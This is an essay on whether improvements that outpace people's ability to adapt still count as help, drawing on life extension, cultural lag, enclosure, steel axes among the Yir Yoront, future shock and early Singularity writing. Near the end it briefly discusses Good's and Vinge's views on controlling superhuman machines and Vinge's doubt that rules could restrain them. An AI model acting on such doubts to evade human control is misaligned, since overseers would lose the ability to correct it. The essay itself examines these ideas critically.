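# Whether change that people cannot keep up with counts as help

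## What it means to ask whether a change is too fast to be help

A benevolent agent (a government, a charity, perhaps one day a machine) may be able to improve people's surroundings faster than they can adjust. Social scientists have long asked whether this still helps them, and philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the question more recently. In this argument, an act counts as help if it is meant to leave its recipients better off and does. Most of the disagreement is about what "better off" requires.

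People cope with a change when they can understand their new surroundings, act in them and hold on to what they value. The adaptation speed of a person, community or institution is the fastest rate of change it can absorb without lasting damage. The claim in dispute, a pacing constraint, is that a benevolent agent should change people's surroundings no faster than they can cope with.

Much of the writing is about one very fast change, the Singularity. This is the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which change could come much faster than people can predict or react to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote early on the subject and also developed an account of what helping is, used "Friendly AI" to mean a very powerful AI designed so that its effects on people are benevolent. Even an AI that fitted this description perfectly would have to act at some speed.

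### A cure for ageing, overnight

The question can also arise without a machine. Suppose a benefactor cures ageing for everyone on earth in a single night, free of charge and without side effects. The philosopher Nicholas Agar points out that ageing raises the odds of dying, in his review of *New Methuselahs*, John K. Davis's 2018 book in favour of life extension. By the figures Davis cites, a person's chance of dying in any given year doubles every seven to ten years after the age of thirty, so at ninety it is at least 64 times what it was at thirty. The cure would stop that rise, though people would still die in other ways, such as car crashes. Taken individually, nearly all the recipients would be better off the next morning.

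If people woke up to find that ageing had ended, the trouble would start with pensions, inheritance, careers, marriages and prison sentences, which all assume that people die more or less on schedule. A pension fund that owes its members an income for life would owe far more than it could pay. *Remember that Professional Ethicists Justify their Wages by Inventing Problems*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, quotes a list of such effects, from fewer job openings as fewer people retire to the length of copyright. It also quotes a warning that property would pass to heirs later and less often, which would squeeze the young. The blogger dismisses these problems as invented, but they are real enough. The magazine Nautilus adds marriage, since having a single partner for life starts to look implausible when lives are so long. The Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, discusses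 John "Sonny" Franzese, who left an American prison at the age of 100 after a fifty-year sentence for bank robbery. Without ageing, fifty years would be a small part of a life, while a life sentence could last for centuries, which no judge intended.

Everyone gets the cure in this case, so the most familiar objection to life extension, unequal access, doesn't apply. That objection is serious. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, argues that if only the wealthy lived longer, they might come to see the poor as biologically distinct and less deserving of moral consideration. In this case the motive is also good and the medicine works, so whatever is still wrong must have a cause other than access, motive or efficacy.

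### Which harms come from speed

Some complaints about the cure would apply even if it had taken two centuries to spread. An article for the World Economic Forum (2018) mentions dictators who live far too long and a society that grows too conservative and averse to risk. These are complaints about the end state, meaning how things stand once a change is complete and people have adjusted to it. Transition harms occur on the way to that end state. A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine the same cure arriving over a hundred years and see which harms go away. In a loosely similar case, American life expectancy at birth rose by about thirty years over the twentieth century, and pension funds, employers and families had most of that century to adjust.

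The test isn't perfect, because the speed of a change can affect its end state. If a cure for aging arrived overnight, whoever held the top job at the time might keep it for centuries, whereas a slow cure would let a few more generations hold it first.

The number of things changing at once also matters. Any one of the broken institutions looks fixable. A legislature could raise the pension age, for example, and people with young bodies could go on working. But they would then keep the jobs that younger people were waiting for, and those younger people couldn't fall back on an inheritance, because nobody is leaving one. Someone who checked each reform separately, assuming nothing else changed, would miss these problems.

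It also matters what kind of good the benefactor does. A vaccine or a rope thrown to a drowning man removes a threat and leaves people in the world they already knew how to live in, while remaking their surroundings requires them to learn a new one. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin draws a related distinction, which the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* explain with two cases of a broken arm. In the first, a rescuer breaks someone's arm while pulling her from the water, and she has no claim against the rescuer. In the second, a man called Wealthy wants to give away money and can do it only by dropping gold bricks from the air. One of them breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky, who gets to keep the gold. Shiffrin thinks Unlucky does have a claim, because Wealthy hurt him to confer a pure benefit and didn't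 save him from anything. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), Shiffrin adds that a patient in a similar position may be glad, all things considered, to have received the benefit and still be entitled to compensation.

One reply, raised in the MIT notes, is that the verdict on Wealthy may depend on the risk that falling gold bricks could kill someone. Another is that the cases may differ only because the swimmer would have agreed to the broken arm if there had been time to ask. Shiffrin answers that the asymmetry remains even when consent is equally likely in both cases, though not everyone will find this obvious.

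The cure for ageing is a rescue for some people and a pure benefit for others. It saves a woman of 88 with a failing heart, and if she loses her pension, that is a harm done in the course of saving her. A healthy man of 25 was in no immediate danger. He gets an enormous benefit decades before he needs it, together with a stalled job market, and on Shiffrin's view he could be delighted with the exchange and still demand compensation. She also mentions a weaker version of her principle, on which a well-meaning benefactor may go ahead if they accept liability for the harm done in delivering the benefit. That would be one way to deal with the harms of a transition, by making whoever sets its speed compensate the people harmed.

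### Three ways it could fail to be help

Someone who says a sudden improvement "would not be help" could mean at least three things, and the cure for ageing shows how they differ.

People who say that a change is too fast to be help may be making a point about the concept of help. On this conceptual reading, helping people means leaving them able to use what they are given, so a library in a language nobody can read does not help the town that receives it, however good the books are. An overnight cure for ageing meets this standard rather well, because people can use a healthy body immediately and without instructions. It does less well if the gift is the extra years and not just the health, since a woman of seventy with no pension and no prospect of a job can do little with the time. Davis writes that people "must arrange our lives within that schedule", meaning the century or so that ageing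 allows. Someone who has already arranged her life may not know how to use another hundred years, but she can probably learn, and meanwhile she is well. The cure is therefore help on the conceptual reading, though people may not be able to make use of the extra years at first.

On the welfare reading, the objection is that the harm done by the transition can exceed the benefit. Whether it does depends largely on the baseline. The MIT notes distinguish a historical model of harm, which compares a person's condition after an event with her condition before it, from a counterfactual model, which compares it with how she would have fared had the event not happened. The historical model handles ageing badly, because anyone already in decline ends up worse off than before whatever happens. The counterfactual model compares the 88-year-old woman's life after the cure with death within a year or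 two, and it would take a great deal of disorder to outweigh that benefit. Famine or war brought on by the collapse of pensions and payrolls could be enough. Short of that, the cure is help on the welfare reading too, though the same cure spread over ten years might have been better help. People who have tried to calculate a best pace are answering a separate question from whether the change helps.

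The agency reading gives the least comfortable verdict. It holds that people are better off only if they can understand and steer their own lives, and the recipients of the overnight cure have just lost much of their ability to do either. They made their plans for a world that no longer exists, and they had no say in the change. Davis sorts people in a world with life extension into Haves, who can get it and take it, Will-nots, who could get it but turn it down, and Have-nots, who have no access. The benefactor has given the Have-nots what they lacked, which is good, but has also extended the lives of the Will-nots, who would have refused. Davis calls refusing proven life extension a "kind of suicide". Agar disagrees, arguing that a person who smokes or climbs Everest accepts worse odds of survival for something else she values, and that someone may likewise prefer a recognisably human life,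 with its usual stages, to a much longer one. If Agar is right, the Will-nots had a reasonable preference and the benefactor overrode it.

The welfare and agency readings also differ on whether a more capable benefactor solves the problem. Suppose a benefactor wisely rewrites the pension rules, reopens the job market and resentences every prisoner in a single night. The transition does people almost no harm, so on the welfare reading the changes count as help. On the agency reading the problem is worse, because people wake up in a society whose workings they had no part in making and do not yet understand. Giving them time or a say in the changes might answer this objection, but better planning can't.

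### Beneficence and paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* defines beneficence as covering actions and rules aimed at benefiting others, and benevolence as the character trait of being disposed to act that way. Because beneficence depends on the aim, an act can be beneficent and still fail to count as help, which is the objection to the overnight cure.

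On one influential view, a person has a duty to help when someone else risks a significant loss to a basic interest, and the person's action is necessary to prevent that loss and likely to succeed. The action must also bring the helper no significant risk or burden, and do the person in danger more good than it burdens the helper. Anyone with a free cure for ageing easily meets these conditions. The moral theorist Bernard Gert denied that there is any such general duty. He held that morality obliges people not to cause harm, but that doing good is an ideal unless a person's role demands it. If Gert is right, the benefactor may take as long as they like to provide the cure, but is responsible for any harm they cause by hurrying. Most moral philosophers accept both duties, so for them the benefactor must weigh a reason to hurry against a reason to be careful.

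Paternalism means doing good to people without asking them. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, says it is controversial because it combines a benevolent end with coercive means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a stricter analysis, in which an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, if that person has not consented, and if the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good. People who are asleep count as not having consented. Few philosophers would defend paternalism unless it prevents a substantial harm or loss, is likely to work, does more good than it risks, and is the least restrictive way of getting the result. The overnight cure fails only the last requirement, since the benefactor could have put the cure in pharmacies and let people choose. An essay quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Rejuvenation Biotechnology as a Full Employment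 Program for Ethicists* likewise assumes that no one should have to use life extension or be kept from it.

Offering the pill through pharmacies would solve less of the problem than one might hope. A Will-not can refuse it, but if most of her neighbours take it, her pension fund still fails along with everyone else's, and the job she was waiting for never opens up. Her surroundings change without her consent. Individual choice protects people's bodies from unwanted help, but it does much less to protect the world they live in, which is what the pacing constraint concerns.

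There is also a dispute about whether the agency reading is separate from the welfare reading. If a person's good consists of things like health, income and a long life, then we can measure whether the cure leaves her better off. But the encyclopedia's entry on paternalism raises the possibility that being respected as an independent agent is itself part of a person's good. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". Anyone who agrees will count lost control as a harm of the transition, alongside lost pensions, and will then have to say how much loss of control is worth accepting to save a life. A strict Kantian will refuse to weigh the two, because she holds that one must never override a competent adult's choices for that adult's own good.

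### What waiting costs

Suppose the benefactor accepts these objections and decides to phase the cure in over ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2002) tells of a kingdom that hands over tens of thousands of people every day to a dragon, which stands for ageing. Even at ten thousand a day, a year's wait would mean 3.65 million deaths. The fable is about delay cost, which is the benefit lost, lives included, when a good change comes later than it could have. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Much of the comparison's force comes from considering only the interests of people who already exist, because they are the ones who die during a delay.

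For someone with nine years to live, a ten-year phase-in is a refusal. She will get no help because it is being delayed so that other people can keep up.

A benefactor who goes slowly can also be charged with paternalism. If they refuse a woman the cure because they think she isn't ready for such a long life, they are putting their judgement of her good in place of hers. Whether this strictly counts as paternalism is debatable. The encyclopedia's entry considers a father who distrusts one child's sense with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away, and the benefactor could likewise say that the cure was theirs to give. A government that banned the sale of someone else's cure could not make that argument. If the delay is meant to protect other people, namely the pensioners and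 the young, it isn't paternalism, and the better justification is Mill's harm principle, which allows limits on a person's liberty to prevent harm to others. But the harm would have to be bad enough to justify letting her die, and disruption to the pension system alone hardly seems bad enough.

The cure for ageing is about as hard a case as the pacing constraint could face, because people die while they wait. Waiting a few years for a better tax code or a faster railway does much less harm, so less disruption from the change would be enough to justify the wait. Even with ageing, the benefactor could stagger the treatment, giving it to the 88-year-old this week and the 25-year-old in thirty years. This would avoid most of the deaths and give the pension funds time to adjust. Staggering works for a medicine because doctors can treat one patient at a time, but not for a new currency or legal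 code that reaches everyone on the same day.

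## 1922 to 1970: social scientists on change that outruns adaptation

In the case of the overnight cure for ageing, medicine changes at once but pension law does not. The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for this kind of gap in *Social Change* (1922). His own examples were forests and factories. Over the next fifty years, other social scientists studied much the same problem in English villages, Aboriginal camps and a lagoon settlement off New Guinea, and they disagreed about whether slower change would have been better.

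### Cultural lag

Ogburn distinguished material culture, which includes houses, machines, raw materials and other physical things, from adaptive culture, the customs, beliefs, laws and institutions that people use to adjust to those things. When material conditions change, adaptive culture has to change too, but it usually does so late. Until it catches up, people live by rules that suited the old conditions better than the new ones. Ogburn called this a period of maladjustment.

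Ogburn's simplest example is forestry in the United States. Early settlers had more trees than they needed, so it made sense to kill and burn them and plant crops between the stumps. Then the population grew, industry needed timber, and bare hillsides began to lose their soil. Ogburn thought the country needed a serious conservation policy soon after the Civil War, yet the conservation movement hardly existed before 1904. He put the lag at a quarter of a century or more.

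Ogburn had better figures for industrial accidents. In 1913 they killed around 25,000 American workers, and about 700,000 accidents disabled someone for four weeks or longer. Injured workers still had to sue their employers for compensation, as if accidents were rare. In Illinois only 53 per cent of those who received compensation got it within two years, and legal expenses took between a tenth and a half of the awards. State compensation laws later made payment almost automatic and made employers bear part of the cost, which gave them a reason to prevent accidents. In one group of iron and steel plants the accident rate fell by about half in the five years after 1912, though Ogburn didn't attribute all of the decline to the laws.

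Ogburn concluded from this theory that societies should adjust as quickly as possible, rather than introduce fewer new machines or introduce them more slowly. He allowed that people might work out the new rules before the new conditions arrived, but this would take a great deal of planning, prediction and control, and he doubted that anyone had so much foresight. People took up steam power to save labour, for example, and it led to changes that had little to do with labour. Similarly, a hunting people who adopted the gun might kill off their own food supply.

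If Ogburn is right about the remedy, cultural lag is weak support for a pacing constraint. A benefactor who foresees the change could pass the compensation law before building the factory. Preparing is harder when habits and family life must adjust as well as laws. *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburn's Culture Theory*, a 1924 review, gives the example of families who moved from farming to industry and whose troubles lasted until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws arrived. The pace of invention also matters. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that, in Ogburn's model, inventions tend to multiply exponentially because each one can combine with all the others. If people adjust at a steady speed, the lags will accumulate.

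A weakness of the theory is that someone has to decide when a lag begins. To say that conservation came 25 years late, Ogburn had to judge when it should have come, which he admitted was difficult, and a sawmill owner would have picked a different date. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a critical history of the idea, argues that social scientists liked it partly because it let them take sides while appearing to measure something. People who say that "the law is behind the technology" often mean that they want a different law. Lags can still be real, as they were for the injured workers in Illinois who were waiting for their money.

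### Polanyi on the rate of change

The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued for slowing the change itself. His book *The Great Transformation* (1944) discusses the English enclosures, in which landlords fenced off open fields and commons that villagers had farmed or grazed by custom. Polanyi accepted that enclosure could be an improvement. Enclosed land was worth more, and where it was still used for crops, it could produce more food without putting people out of work. Turning cropland into sheep pasture was a bigger problem because pasture needs far fewer workers than a wheat field, but even then the wool trade eventually gave work to spinners and weavers.

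Polanyi's concern was how fast people lost their livelihoods compared with how fast they could find new ones. Suppose landlords in one county turn out 100 households a year for five years, and the wool trade can take on 40 households a year. After five years, 300 households have nothing to live on, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half years for work. If the Crown instead limits enclosure to 40 households a year, the same 500 households move from the fields to the wool trade over twelve and a half years, and nobody goes hungry in between. The end state is the same in both cases, and only the harm done on the way there differs.

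Polanyi thought that the Tudor and early Stuart monarchs had slowed enclosure. Later historians tended to call their laws against it futile because the laws failed to stop it. He replied that a policy that can't stop a change can still slow it, and that this may be what saves people. A government often can't choose an economy's direction, but it may have some choice about the speed.

This is a good argument, and it gives adaptation speed a fairly exact meaning, but it assumes that the capacity to absorb people stays the same when the change slows down. In the example, the wool trade hires 40 households a year whatever the landlords do. But spinners need wool and wool needs pasture, so slower enclosure could also slow hiring, and limiting enclosure to 40 households a year might leave the trade with room for only 20. Slower enclosure also delays the better farms, so people go without the extra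 food for longer. Polanyi's case is strongest where new livelihoods grow at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of change, and where people who lose the old ones have nothing to fall back on.

The landlords were not trying to help the villagers, so enclosure does not count here as a failed attempt at help. That would require a change somebody made out of kindness.

### Steel axes for the Yir Yoront

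The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp found a case of change outrunning adaptation in northern Australia. He spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 with the Yir Yoront and neighbouring Aboriginal groups on the western side of Cape York Peninsula, and published "Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians" in 1952. The paper also appeared in a casebook, *Human Problems in Technological Change*.

The donors were missionaries who wanted to raise living standards. They kept out guns, liquor and damaging narcotics and encouraged goods they considered improving. People in the area wanted short-handled steel axes more than anything else from the West, except possibly tobacco. The missionaries therefore kept a stock for sale and gave axes away to whoever came to Christmas parties and other festivals. More steel axes arrived through trade with people near the cattle stations to the south.

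To work out what this might disturb, Sharp looked at everything people did with a stone axe. Only adult men made these axes. The wood, bark and gum for the handle were free to anyone, but the local area had no suitable stone. The axe heads came from quarries 400 miles to the south through a long chain of trading partners. A Yir Yoront man gave his partner about a dozen spears for one axe head. The spears were tipped with barbed stingray spines and became more valuable with distance from the sea, so 150 miles further south a single spear might buy an axe head. Partners did most of this trading at the dry-season ceremonies, which drew hundreds of people.

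Women used the axes more than men did, mainly to cut firewood, but the men owned them. A wife borrowed her husband's. An unmarried woman borrowed from her older brother or father and returned the axe promptly and in good condition. She could say "your axe" or "his axe" but never "my axe". Younger men borrowed from older ones in the same way, so this daily borrowing also reminded everyone who deferred to whom. In ritual the stone axe belonged to one of about two dozen clans, the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, whose myths explained why. The Yir Yoront believed that the world was as their ancestors had left it and would stay that way.

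The steel axe disrupted the trade first. A man who could get one at a mission festival needed his partner in the south less, and the gatherings where partners met became less attractive. The old exchange had been predictable, but Sharp describes the missionary as "highly erratic". Older men lost authority because the missionaries gave axes to women and young men as readily as to elders, and an older man might now have to borrow one from his wife or a boy. The steel axe also did not fit the people's beliefs, since no ancestor had owned one and the clans could not settle whose totem it was. Sharp wrote, in a line quoted in John Taylor's *Goods and Gods*, that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted that the people would give up their totemic beliefs altogether and that anxiety, and perhaps sorcery or apathy, would follow.

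By Sharp's account, they got rather little in return for all this. Steel did some jobs better and lasted longer, but people used it for much the same tasks as stone, and he saw no practical improvement in their standard of living. They spent any time they saved sleeping. Sharp counted this against the axe, which seems unfair, because more sleep is a benefit. Elsewhere the gain was larger. *The revolution of the ax*, a 1959 article about South American peoples, describes how steel spared them the slow work of burning through the trunks of giant trees. It also reports that some of them gave up their liberty to get the tools.

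Whether some of the changes Sharp listed count as damage also depends on whose point of view is taken. A woman who no longer has to ask a man for an axe she uses every day has gained some independence, and her husband has lost some deference. Whether that is a harm is a question about the end state, and it would arise even if the axes had arrived over two centuries. Sharp also acknowledged that many other changes were under way at the same time and that he couldn't isolate the axe's effects. He used the axe to represent European goods in general.

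Still, the case shows that careful screening can miss social effects. The missionaries had asked whether each article was dangerous, and an axe for chopping firewood passed easily. They do not seem to have asked who would own it, or what people had been doing for one another to get the old kind.

### What happened afterwards

Taylor, also an anthropologist, investigated whether the collapse had happened. He began fieldwork in 1968 at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that Anglicans had founded thirty years earlier, and last visited in 1988. Some residents were Yir Yoront, and most of the others came from groups Sharp had studied or from neighbouring groups.

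He found no collapse. Adults and children could recite their main totems without hesitation, and when people took him into the bush they behaved as if the landscape were full of supernatural beings. Women still had to borrow axes from men. Their beliefs had expanded to include new things. In a new myth, God tries to teach the ancestors to read, but they find the letters too hard, so they hand back the pencils and the guns and keep their spears. One clan's story about a burning hut now had a few extra sentences accounting for all the human races. People also invented ceremonies. They used to abandon a hut when someone died in it, but they couldn't do that with a prefabricated government house, so they developed a "house opening", with dancing and a feast, after which another family could move in.

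Taylor thought Sharp had imagined a belief system so complete that it had no room for anything new. Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people and assumed that the other clans had as many. Taylor called the distress Sharp saw in the 1930s "a short-run perturbation" about how to get a regular supply of European goods. The people ended it by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission.

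If Taylor is right, Sharp mistook the temporary difficulties of a transition for the start of their society's collapse, and people coped better than he expected, even though he was an expert who knew them well. This should make us cautious about any outsider, including a benevolent government or machine, who claims to know how fast a community can adapt.

Taylor also describes rape, theft, widespread alcohol abuse, the neglect of children and old people, and fights that fairly often ended in homicide at Edward River. He doesn't explain where these problems came from, so his account doesn't show that axes caused them. But when alcohol caused trouble, people would say that they didn't have the "story" for it and didn't know how to use it yet, which is a clear description of failing to cope. In his thesis, *Of acts and axes* (1984), Taylor adds that the residents still could not run their settlement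 without outside managers. That is a serious failure on the agency reading of help, even though their beliefs survived.

### Mead and the Manus

Unlike the Yir Yoront, who received new things piecemeal and with no plan for how they would fit together, the Manus of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea, replaced almost everything at once. The anthropologist Margaret Mead first visited them in 1928. When she returned in 1953, the village of Peri had moved from stilts in the lagoon to dry land. People wore Western clothes and had abandoned the ghosts that used to police their conduct, along with many of the payments and taboos around marriage. Mead's *New Lives for Old* (1956) is a mostly enthusiastic account of how they made these changes.

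Mead's explanation was that the parts of a way of life hold each other in place. Someone who takes a new kind of job but keeps the old house, the old meals and the old obligations to in-laws will be constantly drawn back to old habits. If the house, the clothes and the food change as well, the new habits support one another. Partial change can leave people stuck among institutions that don't match, and Mead thought that a gradual approach, though meant to ease this condition, could prolong it. Economists later had a similar dispute about fast economic reform.

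Mead's argument fits Ogburn's theory well. If the harm comes from a gap between material conditions and the rules for living with them, then changing both together should leave a small gap, however fast the change is. Her argument fits Polanyi less well. A coherent way of life does not feed a family with no income, and if new work takes ten years to appear, changing clothes and houses at the same time will not bring it sooner.

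The most obvious difference between the two cases is that the Manus chose to change. The American army had come through the islands during the Second World War, and the Kirkus review of *New Lives for Old* describes the contact as voluntary. The islanders admired the Americans' concern for individuals and their generosity with goods. Afterwards a local leader named Paliau organised a movement to remake village life, and the islanders decided for themselves how to use the American model.

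The Yir Yoront also chose, in a way, since nobody forced steel axes on them and they wanted axes more than almost anything else on offer. But they never had a chance to decide together how the axes should come in. Each person accepted a useful tool, and all those separate decisions had consequences for trade and authority. The Manus had a movement that could settle the new rules along with the new things. That difference seems to matter more than consent alone. Selling the cure for ageing in pharmacies ran into the same difficulty as the steel axes.

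It also means that a benefactor can't rely on people to object. Edward Spicer, who edited *Human Problems in Technological Change*, collected cases in which people resisted changes that threatened their basic securities, that they didn't understand, or that someone forced on them. People didn't resist the steel axe. It looked like a better version of a familiar tool, and they were eager to have it.

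The Manus case shows that very fast and very broad change need not wreck a community. But the Manus are only one society, and Mead's account is limited as evidence of how smooth the transition was, because she saw the village before and after it but was away for the 25 years in between. In 1946 and 1947, while she was away, people threw their belongings into the sea, expecting ships full of goods from their ancestors. She also looked for the roots of the change in the old village, which suggests that speed was not the only reason it worked. The case gives much less support to a benefactor who wants to install a whole new way of life overnight, because the benefactor would be doing what the Manus did for themselves.

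### Future shock

Ogburn, Polanyi and Sharp each described a specific problem, such as a missing law, a lost livelihood or a broken trading partnership. Alvin Toffler, a journalist who became a futurist, made a broader claim. In "The Future as a Way of Life", a 1965 article in *Horizon* magazine, he compared rapid social change with the culture shock of a traveller in a strange country, although a traveller can go home. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) quotes the passage, in which Toffler asks readers to picture "not merely an individual but an entire society" moved suddenly into a new world. He called the resulting distress future shock, a term that Yudkowsky later borrowed.

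Toffler turned the article into a bestseller, *Future Shock* (1970). Its central claim is that too much change in too short a time overloads the body and the ability to make decisions. According to APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), the symptoms he listed include anxiety, hostility, violence, physical illness, depression, apathy and withdrawal. A *Time* profile of him, excerpted in Gizmodo's *The Disease of the Future (1970)*, reports his view that the "mass neurosis, irrationality and free-floating violence" of the day were only a foretaste.

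The claim that change itself makes people ill matters more to the question of whether fast improvement is help than anything in Ogburn or Polanyi. If it is true, a benefactor who made only good changes, fixed every pension and found everyone a job would still do harm by going too fast. Better planning would not remove the harm, and the limit on the pace of change would have a basis in human biology.

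Toffler needed to show that change was speeding up and that this was bad for people. On the first point, an essay published by Resilience points out that he traced the growth of cities and energy use back to 1850 but took his figures for economic growth from 1948 to 1965, an unusually good stretch. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote an early reply, a short 1971 piece also called *Future Shock*. He thought technology had altered daily life much faster between 1890 and 1920 than in the thirty years before he was writing, and he put the stress of the late 1960s down largely to social, political and ideological change. If he was right about the dates, the grandparents of Toffler's readers had lived through faster technological change, mostly without the mass breakdown that the theory seems to predict.

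### Points for a wedding

Toffler relied on medical research for the claim that change is bad for people. In 1967 the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published the Social Readjustment Rating Scale, which assigns points to 43 life events. They had asked nearly 400 people to judge how much readjustment each event requires compared with marriage, regardless of whether the event was welcome. Marriage got 50 points, the death of a spouse 100, divorce 73 and being fired 47. Welcome events also got points, such as 28 for an outstanding personal achievement and 13 for a holiday. A person's score is the total for all the events they experienced over a period such as a year.

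On the scale, a woman who marries (50), becomes pregnant (40), has the baby (39) and moves to a new home (20) scores 149. A woman whose husband dies, and whose year is otherwise uneventful, scores 100. The scale therefore implies that the first woman has more to adjust to. If Toffler was right that the amount of change is what harms people, she should also be more likely to fall ill. This may be true, though most people would find it hard to believe.

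Rahe and his colleagues tested the idea on US Navy crews. They recorded the recent life changes of about 2,500 men on three ships, then used the ships' medical records to see who became ill at sea. Sailors were good subjects because those on the same ship share their food, work and doctors. Men with higher life-change scores did fall ill more often, but the correlation was only about 0.12, which means the scores accounted for roughly 1.4 per cent of the variation in illness. A small effect can still matter across a whole population, and change may hurt other people more than healthy young sailors, but this result is far from showing an epidemic of future shock.

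Even the small correlation may not be due to change. The list includes personal injury or illness and changes in sleeping and eating habits, which can be early signs of the illness the score is meant to predict. The score also counts good and bad events together, so a high score may predict illness only because it tends to include more bad events.

In a 1975 study, Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer separated desirable events from undesirable ones. They found that undesirable events were associated with distress and that desirable events largely were not. Weddings and promotions require some adjustment, but there was little sign that they harmed people merely by being changes. This weakens Toffler's case, because the points for welcome events were the part of the evidence that supported his particular claim, while the distress of bereaved and unemployed people could be explained without a new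 theory.

Toffler could reply that the events on the scale happen to one person at a time, in a society that stays much as it was. A bride can ask married friends for advice, and the law already defines marriage. Future shock was supposed to come from changes in the surroundings, where nobody has any experience to pass on. The distinction is fair, so Vinokur and Selzer did not refute him, but the Holmes and Rahe scale never supported him either, because it doesn't measure that kind of change. APF Compass, the futurist newsletter, grants that there is a case on either side but concludes that people have turned out more adaptable than Toffler forecast.

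Without the medical evidence, the general claim that good changes become harmful when there are too many of them is still a conjecture. The more specific worries are better founded. Anyone would consider it undesirable to lose a pension, a trade or their standing in the family, and a fast improvement can cause many such losses in a single year. Someone who wants a benefactor to slow down has a much stronger argument if they can point to these losses and show that a slower pace would prevent them than if they appeal to the amount of change.

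## 1965 to 2001: the first writings on the Singularity

In 1965, the year of Toffler's article on future shock, the British mathematician I. J. Good described change that people would no longer drive. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that human intelligence "would be left far behind". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the century ended. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

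Good's famous passage gives no figure for how fast the intelligence explosion would go, and the only concern it raises is control. The writers who took up his idea over the next 35 years discussed speed much more than he did, and more than they discussed whether people could keep up.

### Vinge on throwing away the rules

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented the best-known version of the idea at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

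Vinge argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation by letting creatures live or die. People can run the test in their heads by asking "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would be as far from people as people are from animals. From the human point of view, this would throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Vinge thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century. He also mentioned a story by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours.

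Vinge did notice that people might fail to absorb so much change, but, oddly, he expected this problem if the Singularity didn't come. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and that such progress, without superhuman minds, would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a worry much like Toffler's. Vinge seems to have assumed that superhuman minds would know what to do with the riches, which leaves open whether anyone else would.

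Vinge was still uneasy about the pace, and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty. But he didn't think anyone could delay them, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. If he was right, it would be pointless to ask developers to slow down. People could still ask the superhuman minds to go slowly once they existed, but Vinge doubted that rules would restrain them either, because a machine with strict rules would lose out to rivals without any.

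### The kindest outcome

Vinge's essay is mostly about danger, but he also considered what would happen if everything went well. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times a person's capabilities, which could satisfy that person's every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. People would then live in "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods". This would be about as much help as anyone could want on the welfare reading, but a serious failure on the agency reading, because people would no longer understand the world they lived in. Vinge added in brackets that one of his wishes might be to become one of the gods.

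He meant this fairly seriously. Much of the essay is about reaching the Singularity through what he called intelligence amplification, which uses computers, networks and perhaps biology to make people more intelligent. His suggestions ranged from letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments to connecting the brain to computers. Amplification matters to the question of pace because a benefactor who finds that people can't keep up with a change might be able to help them adapt faster instead of slowing the change down.

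Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying people was clearly safer than building an AI, but he admitted that he couldn't show it. Amplifying a few individuals would create what one of his reviewers called a sinister elite. People have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be gentler. Vinge hoped that people who were not amplified would be treated benignly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". But people who only appear to be in charge have not kept control of their lives, however content they are.

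Vinge raised a difficulty even for people who wanted to change. He argued that no mind of fixed capacity could last forever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it used to be once it had grown enough and looked back.

The tape loop is an objection to the end state, since someone who reached immortality by slow and comfortable steps would still run out of new thoughts eventually. Growing into a stranger is a different problem, because it may depend at least partly on speed. A woman who becomes much more intelligent over a thousand years can decide at each step whether to take the next one. If the change happens overnight, she makes a single decision about a result she can't picture. Some people will think the slower change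 merely hides the loss. Vinge was fairly relaxed about it. He thought the later being would be everything the earlier one was and much more, and that the new era would be too different to judge by ordinary ideas of good and evil. His view offers little help to a benefactor who has to decide what to do at the start.

### Slow and fast transitions

In September 1998 the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, debated Vinge's idea on their email list. The economist Robin Hanson took part and collected the best of the exchange. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) begins with Hal Finney asking whether people could understand posthumans at all.

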